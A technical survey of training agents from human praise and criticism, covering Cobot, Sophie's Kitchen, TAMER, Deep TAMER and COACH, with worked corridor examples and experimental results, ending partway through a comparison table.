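# Learning from human evaluative feedback and its relation to approval-directed AI safety proposals

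## Training agents by praise and criticism

Learning from human evaluative feedback is a branch of machine learning in which a person trains a computer agent by judging its behaviour. The person watches the agent, which may be a robot, a game character or a program in a chat room, and occasionally signals how good its behaviour was. The agent then adjusts. The signal is usually a button press or a spoken "yes" or "no", but Poole and Lee (2021), in *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback*, also count facial expressions, tone of voice and the brain's electrical response within about half a second of seeing a mistake. The field grew out of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn by trial and error from numerical rewards. Researchers often call the method shaping, a term from animal training, where a trainer reinforces closer and closer approximations of a trick.

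Knox and Stone (2009) formalized the problem in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*. An agent picks an action in each of a sequence of situations. A person who watches and knows how to measure success at the task occasionally sends a positive or negative number that is correlated with their assessment of what the agent has just done. From these numbers, the agent must learn to do as well as it can on that measure, which it never sees. Most of the difficulty is that the numbers are only correlated with the person's assessment, so the designer has to decide what they stand for before any algorithm can use them. A positive number might mean that the last action was the right one, or only that it was better than the agent's usual effort. It might also be a reward that the agent should try to collect as often as it can.

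Feedback has two main rivals as a way to pass knowledge to an agent without programming it, and Knox, Fasel and Stone (2009), in *Design Principles for Creating Human-Shapable Agents*, sum up all of them as showing, telling and shaping. In a demonstration the person does the task, often by remote control, and the agent copies. With advice the person tells the agent what to do when some condition holds. Either message contains far more information than a bare "good". But a demonstrator has to be able to do the task, and Knox and Stone give helicopter piloting in simulation as one that only an expert can perform. Many robots also have more joints than anyone could steer from a simple control panel. A novice can still see whether the helicopter is flying steadily. Advice runs into a different trouble, since a trainer often knows that the agent did badly without knowing why, and then has nothing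 to advise. (In 2009 advice usually had to come in a scripting language or through a hand-built parser as well, an obstacle that language models have since largely removed.)

For many tasks, nobody knows how to write a formula for success, and feedback also spares the designer from having to write one. It may reduce the number of trials an agent needs as well. Knox and colleagues observe that a faster processor does not speed up learning for a robot that acts ten times a second and needs ten thousand samples, and that a robotic car cannot take a thousand attempts at learning to drive on mountain roads. If a watching human can cut the number of attempts, the reduction may be worth the human's time.

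### The vocabulary, in a short corridor

The technical terms come from reinforcement learning, and a small example can define them. A robot stands in a corridor with a left cell, a middle cell and a door at the right end. Each cell is a *state*, the situation as the agent perceives it. In either cell the robot has two *actions*, stepping left and stepping right. If it steps left from the left cell, it hits the wall and stays in place. A *policy* is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state, such as always stepping right or tossing a coin. The *reward* is a number the agent receives after each action, here 1 for reaching the door, which ends the run, and 0 for anything else. Textbooks call a problem of this form a Markov decision process. "Markov" refers to the assumption that what happens next depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

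A reinforcement learner ordinarily looks past the next reward. It tries to maximise the *return*, which is the sum of future rewards, with later ones usually counted for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the *discount factor*, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ at 0.9, a robot that walks straight from the left cell to the door has a return of 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9. An agent with γ at 0 is called *myopic*, because only the next reward counts. For a myopic robot in the left cell, both directions have a return of 0, since neither step gives an immediate reward.

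The *action value*, written Q(s,a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. Suppose the policy is "always step right". In the middle cell, stepping right has an action value of 1. Stepping left has a value of 0.81, because the robot then needs two more steps to reach the reward and each extra step multiplies the reward by 0.9. The *advantage* of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy would do on average in the same state. Since this policy always steps right, stepping right has an advantage of 0 and stepping left has an advantage of −0.19.

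If the robot instead follows the coin-tossing policy, a step right from the middle cell is still worth 1, but a step left is worth only about 0.58, because a robot that moves at random may take a long time to come back. The average of the two is about 0.79, so the step right has an advantage of about +0.21. The move and its reward are the same as before, but the advantage differs because the rest of the robot's behaviour does. A trainer who praises improvement will therefore praise that step in a clumsy robot but not in a competent one.

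### Feedback as one more reward

The simplest way to involve a person in this scheme is to let them supply the reward. The designer substitutes the number from the button for r in the formula and runs a standard algorithm. If the trainer in the corridor presses +1 for every step to the right, the straight walk from the left cell has a return of 1 + 0.9 = 1.9. Praise accumulates, so an agent might go round in circles to collect more of it. The earliest experiments treated feedback as reward in this way.

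*A Social Reinforcement Learning Agent* (Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, 2000) describes an attempt to train an agent, Cobot, by praise and criticism from the users of LambdaMOO, a text-based virtual world. Cobot spent most of its time in the Living Room, a chat room where five to twenty people were usually present. It already answered questions and reported who talked to whom, and the regulars liked it. In May 2000 the researchers let it speak unprompted. Every few minutes Cobot chose among nine actions: staying silent, four ways of raising sport or politics, two kinds of "roll call" (a local word game in which users sign up to a sentiment), a remark on the mood of the room, and an introduction between two users.

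Anyone present could type a command to reward or punish Cobot. It also counted gestures that users already made to one another, treating a hug as mild praise and a spanking as mild punishment. The program credited each signal to its most recent unprompted action and the state it had been in, then passed some of the credit back to earlier actions, as reinforcement-learning algorithms do with any reward. Isbell and colleagues made one adjustment for human rewards by having Cobot learn separately for each user and mix the resulting policies according to who was in the room. They expected a few enthusiasts to do most of the training and did not want them to dictate Cobot's behaviour to everyone else.

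In five months Cobot took 63,123 unprompted actions and received 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, about one for every twenty actions. Of those users, 218 gave 20 or fewer, while "User M" gave 594. For most people the learned policy stayed close to random choice, which is unsurprising given how little feedback they gave. For User M it chose roll calls 99 per cent of the time. For "User S", who gave 69 rewards and punishments, it made social remarks with a probability of 0.38, against 0.11 under random choice. When User M came into the room, Cobot's behaviour shifted sharply towards M's preferences. A few policies also depended on circumstances. User O, for instance, seemed to dislike roll calls mainly when there had just been several. The method therefore worked for people who had consistent preferences and expressed them, but the evidence comes from a handful of users in a setting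 that, as Isbell and colleagues say, nobody could replicate.

For *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers* (2006), Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal built a video game called Sophie's Kitchen, in which a simulated robot, Sophie, must learn to bake a cake. She has to put flour and eggs in a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. The kitchen has about 10,000 states, with two to seven actions available in each. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, count as disasters, which give a reward of −1 and restart the attempt. Eighteen people trained Sophie and were paid between $5 and $10, depending on how well she baked afterwards. They could direct her only by dragging a mouse to send a reward anywhere between −1 and 1, at any moment they liked.

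Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard algorithm that keeps a running estimate of every action value. After each action, it moves the relevant estimate part of the way (30 per cent in this experiment) towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Thomaz and colleagues set the discount factor at 0.75, so a reward four steps further off counted for about a third as much. Such an agent learns slowly. In the corridor, with these settings and a reward only at the door, the first success raises the estimate for stepping right from the middle cell from 0 to 0.3, while the estimate for stepping right from the left cell stays at 0. The second success raises the left cell's estimate to only about 0.07. Even so, 17 of the 18 people succeeded in teaching Sophie to bake.

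In 2011, Patrick Pilarski and colleagues applied the idea to a controller for a simulated upper-arm prosthesis. The controller learned to turn electrical signals from muscles into arm movements, using occasional numerical feedback from a person. Their algorithm was an actor-critic method, in which one component (the critic) estimates future return and another (the actor) adjusts the policy using that estimate. It produced working controllers without detailed knowledge of the task. Feedback suits this problem unusually well because patients can tell whether the arm went where they meant it to go, even though they cannot demonstrate the movement with a missing arm and few could program a controller. The experiment showed that the approach was feasible in simulation, but not that it would work in a prosthesis that a patient wears all day.

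### What people do with a reward button

An algorithm that treats human feedback as reward assumes that each signal concerns something the agent has already done, that people give praise and criticism equally readily, and that the same behaviour earns the same reward over time. Thomaz and colleagues tested whether people give feedback this way and found that they largely do not.

The clearest departure is that many participants used rewards to suggest what the agent should do next. Participants could attach a reward to a particular object by clicking on it. The instructions described these rewards as feedback, and the algorithm ignored which object was clicked, so the choice of object served only as evidence of what people meant. Rewards meant as feedback would go to the object Sophie had last used, but for eight participants fewer than half did. Thomaz and colleagues then looked at an unambiguous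 case. When Sophie faces the shelf and there is an empty bowl or tray on it, she has done nothing with that object that could deserve praise, so a reward for it must be a hint to pick it up. Fifteen of the eighteen participants gave such rewards.

Q-learning credits praise to the last action, even when the trainer reasonably means it as a hint about the next one. Suppose the corridor robot has just bumped the wall, and its trainer, hoping to encourage a step to the right, presses "good" a moment before the robot moves. The algorithm credits the bump and raises its value estimate for walking into the wall.

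People also praise more than they criticise. In the kitchen task, 69.8 per cent of rewards were positive on average. Most participants already showed this bias in the first quarter of training, well before Sophie was behaving correctly, so her improvement does not fully explain it. Several told the researchers they thought she would learn better from encouragement. Thomaz and colleagues also suggest that punishment felt useless to trainers, because a Q-learning agent shows no immediate reaction to it and so seems to be ignoring them. Both explanations are plausible, and the first study could not separate them.

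The evidence on whether people keep giving feedback is mixed. Cobot's average reward fell over the five months, which would be a sign of failure in an ordinary reinforcement-learning experiment. Isbell and colleagues give two other explanations. One is that people get bored, so a joke they once rewarded later annoys them, though the researchers admit that they could not measure this properly. The other is that satisfied people stop giving feedback. Users M and S both gave less over time, even though Cobot's policies had come to match their preferences closely. This is a particular problem for treating feedback as reward. If silence counts as a reward of zero, an action that used to earn 1 and now earns 0 seems to have got worse, when the trainer may have nothing left to correct.

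Thomaz and colleagues expected the same decline, but their participants' rate of feedback rose over the first three quarters of the session. On average, participants gave 0.77 rewards per action. In interviews, they said they gave more feedback once they realised it was having an effect. Many described Sophie as learning in stages, with sudden large improvements, which is a fair description of how Q-learning looks from outside. The two results probably differ because the situations did. Sophie's trainers had one session, a definite goal and a payment that depended on reaching it, while Cobot's were chatting with friends and had no reason to keep training a program that already amused them. If so, feedback tapers off over months when trainers are contented and unpaid, but designers can't assume that it will or won't in general.

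Neither team trained a second agent that interpreted the same signals differently, so we can't tell how much the mismatch harms learning. Thomaz and Breazeal came closer to measuring this in *Teachable Robots* (2008), a series of five experiments with Sophie. According to a summary by MacQuarrie (2012), giving people a separate way to offer guidance cut the number of actions Sophie needed to learn the task by 39 per cent. Some of that gain must come from the extra information rather than a cleaner reward signal. When another version of the game let people reward Sophie herself rather than the kitchen in general, the balance between positive and negative rewards evened out. When Sophie could respond to a punishment by undoing her last action, people felt less ignored and she learned faster. These changes to the interface brought people's signals closer to what the algorithm assumed, but the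 algorithm still treated them as reward. Knox and Stone instead changed how the algorithm interpreted the signals, on the grounds that a human's judgement and an environment's reward contain different information.

Starting in 2014, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, and later others, proposed using human approval to guide systems far more capable than a chat-room character or a simulated cook. In that proposal, the agent takes whichever action it expects its overseer to rate most highly.

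## TAMER and feedback as a full judgement of an action

Knox and Stone (2008) had already built, on a small scale, an agent that takes whichever action it expects a person to rate most highly. *TAMER* (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) described the method and used it to teach a program to play Tetris. Like Cobot and Sophie, a TAMER agent learns from "good" and "bad", but it does not try to maximize praise over time. It predicts how the trainer would respond to each available action and takes the one with the best predicted response. It is myopic because it considers nothing beyond that response.

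Knox and Stone argue that TAMER doesn't need to look ahead because the trainer has already considered an action's later consequences when judging it. Without such feedback, the myopic robot in the corridor had no reason to prefer moving right over moving left in its first cell.

Ordinary reinforcement learners have to look ahead because rewards come late. A program that learns checkers by playing typically receives a reward of 0 until the game ends, and after a loss it has to work out which moves were to blame. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem, and much of reinforcement learning, including the slow backward spread of value in Q-learning, exists to solve it. Knox and colleagues point out that a person watching the game can spare the program most of this work. She can press "bad" as soon as she sees a poor move, even if it loses no pieces right away, because she expects it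 to lose the game later. The only delay is the time she needs to judge the move and press the button. Since her rating already reflects the move's eventual consequences, it is closer to an action value than to a reward. An agent that added up her future ratings would count some of those consequences twice.

If this is right, the problem becomes supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples that come with answers. Each action is an example and the trainer's feedback is its label. This speeds up learning in the corridor. Q-learning, with Sophie's settings and a reward only at the door, raised its estimate for stepping right from the left cell to about 0.07 after two successful runs. Suppose a TAMER agent also moves its estimate 30 per cent of the way towards each new signal, and its trainer presses +1 whenever it steps right from that cell. The estimate rises from 0 to 0.3 after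 one press and to 0.51 after two, whether or not the robot has ever reached the door.

The argument holds only if the trainer is paying attention and knows the task well enough to foresee an action's consequences. Knox and colleagues present the argument as a conjecture they had not tested directly, and cite the Tetris results as support.

### The algorithm

Write H(s,a) for the feedback the trainer would give to action a in state s. The agent never sees this function, so it learns an estimate, Ĥ(s,a). A learned function that predicts a person's feedback, or the reward that would explain it, is a *reward model*. At each time step, the agent in Knox and Stone's 2009 version does the following:

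1. It reads h, the trainer's feedback since the previous step. Pressing a button several times makes the signal stronger.
2. If h is not 0, it subtracts the model's prediction for its last action from h and adjusts the model by a fraction of the difference. If h is 0, it leaves the model alone.
3. It observes the new state s and computes Ĥ(s,a) for every available action.
4. It takes the action with the highest prediction.

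Skipping the update when h is 0 avoids the problem that silence caused for Cobot, since the estimates no longer fall when a trainer looks away or stops giving feedback because she is satisfied. But the agent also learns nothing from a trainer who stays silent on purpose.

The model only has to rank the actions in each state as the trainer would, so that Ĥ(s,a₁) is greater than Ĥ(s,a₂) whenever H(s,a₁) is greater than H(s,a₂). Its predictions may never reach the size of the real signals, because the agent sees few of them and adjusts its model in small steps. The need for only a ranking within each state also helps to explain why the model takes both the state and the action as input. When Knox and colleagues tried to predict feedback from the state alone, the agent learned little or nothing. With that design, a trainer would have to convey a ranking of every state in the game, whereas with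 TAMER she only has to make the model rank the best action in each state highest.

The model of the trainer's feedback also has to adapt over time. Knox and colleagues expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improved. Someone teaching a dog to jump and touch a circle on a wall first rewards it for approaching the wall, then for touching it, then only for touching it higher up. TAMER updates its model after every signal, so recent feedback gradually replaces old feedback. But the example is hard to reconcile with the claim that feedback is a full judgement of an action, because walking up to the wall has much the same consequences in the third week as in the first, and only the trainer's expectations have changed.

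In code, TAMER differs only slightly from ordinary reinforcement learning. In a supplement to the 2009 paper, Knox and Stone explain how to convert Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning that estimates the value of the policy it is currently following, into TAMER. The programmer sets the discount factor to 0, replaces the environment's reward with h, skips the update when h is 0 and makes the agent always take its top-rated action. The programmer also removes the mechanism that passes credit back to earlier steps and makes each update smaller.

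A reinforcement learner that always takes its top-rated action may settle on the first thing that works and never find anything better, so designers usually make it try other actions at random. TAMER can do without this because the trainer's negative feedback leads the agent to try other actions. Suppose the corridor robot begins with every prediction at 0 and steps left into the wall. Its trainer presses "bad" and the prediction for stepping left drops to −0.3. Stepping right, still at 0, now has the highest prediction, so the robot tries it. Knox and Stone acknowledge that this fails if the trainer does not know about a good action, because she will never punish the agent for missing it.

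It also relies on trainers being willing to punish, and most of Sophie's trainers preferred to praise. A mediocre action that earns steady encouragement will remain the highest rated. Knox and Stone gave their Tetris trainers suggestions that seem designed to prevent this. If the player was not doing what they wanted, trainers could punish more often and praise less until the desired move appeared, then reward it heavily.

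TAMER ignores the environment's own reward, even in games that have a score. Knox and Stone leave it out because a reward function fixes which behaviour is best, and they wanted the trainer alone to decide that. A household robot, for example, should perhaps behave differently for different owners. Knox and colleagues also object that simply adding the reward to the trainer's feedback would mix a judgement about the long term with a number about the present moment, so the agent could no longer treat the result as a label. Someone would also have to decide how many points a "good" is worth for each task, and probably for each trainer.

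### Which action did the trainer mean?

In Tetris, pieces land slowly enough for a person to rate each placement before the next one. Many tasks move faster. In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car must rock back and forth between two hills to gather enough speed to climb one of them. The agent acted about every 150 milliseconds, so by the time a trainer had seen something she liked and pressed the button, the car had taken several more actions.

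Knox and Stone handle the delay by dividing the credit for each signal among recent time steps. They assume that the trainer was responding to one particular action and describe her delay by a probability density f, a curve whose area over any interval is the probability that the delay falls in that interval. The credit for a time step is the probability that she meant that step:

c = ∫ f(x) dx, taken from the time since the step ended to the time since it began

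For Mountain Car they assumed that every delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds was equally likely and that no other delay was possible. The density is then 1/0.4, or 2.5 per second, inside that window and 0 outside it. If the button press comes just as a time step ends, the last four steps receive these credits:

| Time step | Seconds before the press | Time inside the window | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
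| Most recent | 0 to 0.15 | none | 0 |
| Second | 0.15 to 0.30 | 0.10 s | 0.25 |
| Third | 0.30 to 0.45 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |
| Fourth | 0.45 to 0.60 | 0.15 s | 0.375 |

The credits add up to 1. The most recent step gets none because nobody could have reacted to it yet.

The agent then compares the signal with the average of its predictions, weighted by each step's credit. Suppose it predicted feedback of 0.2 for the second step and 0.4 for each of the third and fourth. The weighted average is 0.25 × 0.2 + 0.375 × 0.4 + 0.375 × 0.4 = 0.35. If the trainer presses +1, the error is 0.65, and the agent adjusts its model in proportion to that error and to each step's credit. On any single press, some of the credit will go to the wrong action. Over many presses these mistakes should partly cancel, since the action the trainer likes will keep appearing in the window while its neighbours vary.

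TAMER credits feedback only to past actions, so it makes no provision for trainers who use rewards as hints about what to do next. Knox and colleagues suspected that such hints were common. For example, an owner who shouts "No!" when a dog stares at a cupcake is warning the dog not to eat it. They thought an agent that could recognise these signals would learn better, but saw no obvious way to divide credit between past and future actions. In the experiments, Knox and Stone instead asked trainers not to reward future actions. This was sensible, but it means the results come from people who were told to give feedback in the form the algorithm expects. Sophie's trainers, most of whom gave hints, might have had less success with TAMER.

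### Tetris and Mountain Car

The Tetris agent chose a final position for each piece from a list of legal ones, rather than steering the piece as it fell. It described the board by 22 numbers, such as the height of each column and the number of covered holes, and predicted the trainer's feedback from how a placement would change them. The prediction was a weighted sum, with the weights learned from feedback. Nine people trained agents, five with a background in artificial intelligence and four with none in computer science.

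TAMER learned very quickly but levelled off at a score that was low by the standards of the field. By the third game, its agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The strongest comparable program that learned without a human cleared about 5 lines in its third game and took 120 games to reach 50. Knox and Stone note that an earlier version had cleared about 42 lines by game three, but its designers rejected it because its play had collapsed by game five. Methods that adjust the policy only after it has played many games ended up far ahead of TAMER. A genetic algorithm showed no improvement for its first 500 games, then reached an average of 586,103 lines after 3,000, and another such method reached 348,895 after 5,000.

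The reason it stopped is less clear. Knox and Stone suggest two technical causes: small, constant updates have often failed in Tetris, and a weighted sum of 22 numbers may be good enough to describe a strong policy but too crude to predict a person's feedback on each move. The trainers may also have set the limit, since most of them gave no more feedback after the fifth game and said they did not think they could improve the agent further. We can't separate these explanations without an experiment that gives the same model better labels.

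The published scores come from each trainer's third run, after two practice runs, so a first-time trainer would have used more than three games. An experienced trainer could presumably get the faster result without practice.

Nineteen people trained agents in Mountain Car, each for three runs of 20 attempts, with the first run counted as practice. Knox and Stone compared these agents with two versions of Sarsa, one tuned for the best total score after 3 attempts and the other for the best total after 20. On average, the TAMER agents did better than the first version throughout. They did better than the second for about five attempts, after which it did about as well as they did. Over the whole run, the TAMER agents spent less total time reaching the goal than either version. If anything, the comparison favoured Sarsa, because Knox and Stone did not count the many trial runs they used to tune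 it.

An agent's performance depended considerably on its trainer. Agents with the five best trainers consistently outperformed both versions of Sarsa, while agents with the five worst did somewhat worse than the version tuned for 20 attempts. Technical knowledge does not seem to explain the difference, since the four trainers without a computer science background did as well as the other fifteen or slightly better. Some of the gap is probably luck, because Knox and Stone picked the best and worst trainers by their results, which would produce a gap even among equally skilled trainers. Even so, a method that treats each signal as a correct label will pass the trainer's mistakes on to the agent, so careful trainers should get better agents.

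Both experiments measured success by the game's own reward, which was based on lines cleared in Tetris and time to the goal in Mountain Car. The agent did not use this score, but the trainers knew it and were told to maximise it. The best Tetris trainer won a choice of vodka or dinner. Knox and Stone warned the Mountain Car trainers that "merely getting the car to the goal is not good enough", because they worried that trainers would be satisfied too soon. Comparing TAMER with Sarsa requires a common score, but that score does not show whether people can use TAMER to get the behaviour they personally want, which was one of the main reasons for leaving the environment's reward out. Judged by what the trainer wants, a Tetris agent that clears 66 lines might count as a success if its trainer is happy with it and has stopped giving feedback.

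### Adding the environment's reward

When a reward function does exist, ignoring it wastes information. Human feedback provides a lot of information about each action, but people make mistakes, get bored and accept low standards. The environment's reward defines success but provides very little information until late in the task. In *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, Knox and Stone (2010) therefore tried to use human feedback to speed up early learning and the environment's reward to improve final performance. They tested eight ways of helping a Sarsa agent over 500 attempts, using two reward models from the 19 Mountain Car trainers, one from a typical trainer and one from the best.

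The most effective method left Sarsa's learning rule alone and changed only how the agent chose its actions. The agent took the action with the highest value of

Q(s,a) + w × Ĥ(s,a)

where w is a weight that shrinks by 2 per cent after each attempt. At first the agent mostly does what the trainer would have approved of. After 100 attempts the weight is down to about 13 per cent of its original size, and what the agent has learned from the reward increasingly takes over. Several of the methods beat both Sarsa alone and the typical trainer's TAMER agent, in final performance and in total reward along the way. Even 1,000 attempts did not bring Sarsa alone up to the level of most of the successful combinations. Against the best trainer's model, only two methods did better in total reward, and both of them influenced the choice of actions without touching the learning rule.

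One of the less successful methods turned the trainer's model into a score for each state and rewarded the agent for moving to states with higher scores. This made little difference. Knox and Stone take this as a sign that feedback mostly carries information about which action is better in a given state, as TAMER assumes, and not about which states are good to be in. They also admit that the trainers might have adapted to an agent that could use only that kind of information. Another method followed the older idea of treating feedback as reward. It added the predicted feedback to the environment's reward, with a weight that faded in the same way, and also did better than Sarsa alone.

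Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, then let the agent learn from human feedback and the MDP's reward at the same time, so that the human did not have to finish training first. *Learning from human-generated reward*, Knox's doctoral dissertation of the same year, also studied how trainers behave when the experimenter changes their perceived role or makes the agent misbehave on purpose, and its experiments on discounting pointed to methods more effective than TAMER. Li, Hung and colleagues, in *Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework*, investigated how an agent's behaviour outside the task could draw more and better feedback from its trainer. Knox, Stone and Breazeal, in *Training a Robot via Human Feedback*, moved TAMER from simulations to a physical robot, which they taught several behaviours without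 changing the algorithm between them.

### Deep TAMER

These early agents used a simple model to predict feedback from a few numbers chosen by a designer, such as column heights. *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017) replaced the simple model with a deep neural network that takes the screen image as input. The paper tested this approach on the Atari game Bowling, which much of the reinforcement learning of the time played poorly. Agents trained for days with then-recent methods scored between 35 and 70 points out of a possible 270.

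A network that learns from pixels normally needs far more examples than a person could supply. Two consecutive screen images, the least the agent needs to see which way the ball is moving, contain 51,200 numbers. Warnell and colleagues reduced the amount of human feedback needed in two ways. Before collecting any feedback, they trained part of the network to compress screens from random play into 100 numbers and reconstruct the screens from those numbers. They then kept that part fixed, so only a small network on top of it had to learn from the trainer. They also stored all the feedback and reused it many times. Trainers gave feedback about once every 25 time steps, but the agent updated its model from stored feedback every 10 steps.

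Nine people each trained an agent for 15 minutes, after a 10-minute practice session. On average, the agents passed their trainers' own scores after 7 minutes and a professional game tester's score by the end. Six of the nine agents finished ahead of their trainers. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images in the same time. The result supports one of the oldest arguments for feedback over demonstration, that people can judge play better than their own. However, the experiment used only one game, and each trainer's score comes from only two plays of it, so the professional's score is the more convincing benchmark. The 15 minutes also exclude the first stage of training.

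Warnell and colleagues had to change the credit window as well. They spread the credit for each signal over actions from the previous 4 seconds, which worked better than a curve based on human reaction times. This was probably because trainers tended to wait until they had seen how many pins fell, usually 2 to 4 seconds after the throw or spin that mattered, so they could rate a throw by its result. A Tetris trainer has to rate a placement even though the hole it leaves may not cause trouble until many pieces later. This requires something much closer to the foresight that Knox and Stone's argument depends on.

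## COACH and feedback relative to current behaviour

A TAMER agent predicts one human response to each action in each state, regardless of how it normally behaves there. Knox and Stone knew that trainers raise their standards, and relied on new feedback to replace the old. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) argued that the shifting standard is informative and that people judge an action against what the learner usually does. On this view, "good" means "better than usual" and the signal resembles an advantage. They based their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on this idea.

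People may have given Cobot less feedback over time because they were judging it relative to its current behaviour and stopped praising improvement when nothing was left to improve, but they may also have become bored. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore looked for clearer evidence by testing whether people would praise or punish the same action in the same state depending on how the learner had behaved before.

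### One step by three dogs

Participants recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, trained a virtual dog to cross a grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. They learned in advance whether their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and saw examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them by a needlessly long route, and a good dog took the shortest permitted one. After every step, participants set a slider between −50 and 50. Its labels included scolding and a mild electric shock for punishment, and praise and treats for reward, with "Do Nothing" at 0.

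The dog did not actually learn. In the first two runs it behaved as its label suggested, and in the third every dog took the alright route, whatever feedback it had received. All participants therefore rated an identical first step in the last run:

| Dog's behaviour in the first two runs | Mean feedback on the step | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

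The first group differed significantly from each of the others, which did not differ significantly from one another. Tiredness cannot explain this, because everyone had trained for the same number of runs. A function of state and action alone cannot explain it either, since it would have to be both positive and negative for the same step. Some participants, though, must have punished the dog that had improved, unlike the others, because the mean is so far below the median.

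Participants' feedback fits "better than usual" less well than the change of sign suggests. A dog that always takes the long route does as well as usual when it starts on it again, so the advantage of that step is 0. But participants gave that step a mean of −18.3, the lowest of the three. They may have been comparing the dog with the good one in the examples, or been annoyed that it had ignored two runs of criticism. Either way, past behaviour affected their feedback but was not their only standard.

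One pre-programmed step also can't show how people respond to a learner that changes gradually under their training, or whether they give larger rewards for larger improvements. Participants had been told how good their dog was, so the study does not test whether they would have worked it out by watching. MacGlashan and colleagues do not report how many people took part.

### Why a shifting standard can help

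Suppose a learner has three actions in some state, with action values of 0, 5 and 10, and that its behaviour elsewhere stays fixed so that these values do not change. Subtracting the learner's average in that state gives the advantages:

| What the learner does in this state | Average value | Worst action | Middle action | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost always the worst action | 0 | 0 | +5 | +10 |
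| Each action equally often | 5 | −5 | 0 | +5 |
| Almost always the best action | 10 | −10 | −5 | 0 |

A trainer gives the middle action +5 when the learner is performing poorly and −5 when it is performing well, as happened with the alright route in the dog study. MacGlashan and colleagues use a similar three-action argument to connect the advantage with standard practice in animal training. Trainers praise an intermediate behaviour until the animal has mastered it, then punish it. They give larger rewards for larger improvements, and they gradually stop rewarding behaviour that has become a habit.

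Praise for intermediate steps gives the learner a direction to move in even if it has never tried the best action. Varying the size of the reward shows the learner which behaviour matters most. Gradually reducing praise leaves the trainer with less to do, and she can stop giving feedback when the agent is good enough, without switching it from a training mode to a working one.

### Putting a person in place of the critic

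COACH takes its learning rule from policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. Write π(s,a) for the probability that the policy chooses action a in state s, and θ for the adjustable numbers that determine these probabilities. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change θ so that a quantity rises fastest. A standard theorem gives this direction for the policy's expected return, ρ:

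∇ρ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ ∇π(s,a) Q(s,a)

Here d(s) measures how often the policy visits state s, with later visits counted for less. In words, the agent should raise the probability of each action in proportion to its action value. It cannot compute the whole sum, but each action it takes provides a sample, so it can make a small change every time:

Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s,a) / π(s,a)

The learning rate α sets the size of the change, and f is a score for the action. Dividing by π(s,a) stops common actions from gaining ground merely because they come up more often. On average, the change points in the right direction if the average score has the form

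Q(s,a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any number that depends on the state but not on the action. This number drops out because the probabilities of all the actions in a state must add up to 1. A push that is equally strong for every action would raise the probability of one only by lowering the others, and across all the actions these changes cancel.

The advantage has this form, with v(s) equal to the average value of the learner's behaviour in that state. In an ordinary actor-critic method, such as the one Pilarski used for the simulated prosthesis, a learned critic estimates the advantage. If a person's feedback already estimates the advantage, the program needs no critic and can use the number from the button as f. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that with such a trainer COACH reaches a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

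A COACH agent becomes more likely to repeat actions that earned praise and, unlike a TAMER agent, makes no predictions about the trainer. Suppose the corridor robot is equally likely to step left or right, and uses a softmax policy, which gives each action a preference number and makes actions with higher numbers more likely. With a learning rate of 1, one press of +1 after a step right raises the probability of stepping right from 50 to about 73 per cent, and a second press raises it to about 82. If the trainer gives no feedback, f = 0 and the policy doesn't change.

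Because v(s) can be chosen freely, COACH can also tolerate trainers who praise more than they criticise, as Sophie's did. If a trainer adds 3 to every rating in the table above, the average update stays the same, though individual updates become noisier. The guarantee still requires the differences between ratings to be correct, so it does not cover a trainer who presses +1 for any improvement, large or small, because her feedback conveys only the sign of the advantage.

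### Delays and traces

When a robot acts many times a second, feedback must be credited to the actions the trainer meant. The real-time version of COACH shifts each signal back by a fixed number of steps to allow for reaction time, then spreads it over earlier actions with an *eligibility trace*, a fading record of recent policy changes that feedback can strengthen or reverse. At every step, the program multiplies the old trace by a number λ (lambda), between 0 and 1, and adds the direction ∇π(s,a)/π(s,a) for the newest action in the record. When feedback f arrives, the program multiplies the whole trace by f and uses the result to update the policy. An action k steps before the newest one in the record therefore counts λᵏ times as much.

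MacGlashan and colleagues let the trainer choose between a short and a long trace by pressing different buttons. On their robot, which acted every 33 milliseconds, the +1 and −1 buttons used a λ of 0.95, so an action taken one second before the newest counted about a fifth as much. The +4 button, which the trainer could use to reward a whole sequence at once, used a λ of 0.9999, so an action taken a minute before the newest still counted more than four-fifths as much. TAMER's credit window, by contrast, divides one signal among a few recent steps.

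### Simulated trainers and a real robot

Before working with the robot, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH, TAMER and Q-learning in a small grid where the agent had to walk around a row of forbidden cells. A program simulated the trainer and gave one of three kinds of feedback. They ran each combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
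|---|---|---|---|
| The task's own reward, mostly at the goal | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Did poorly without a trace; learned more slowly than Q-learning with one |
| Praise for each correct move | Did poorly, because it avoided finishing | Learned well, slightly ahead of COACH | Learned well |
| The exact advantage of each move | Still did poorly in 14 per cent of runs after 100 attempts | Never improved in 29 per cent of runs | Learned best |

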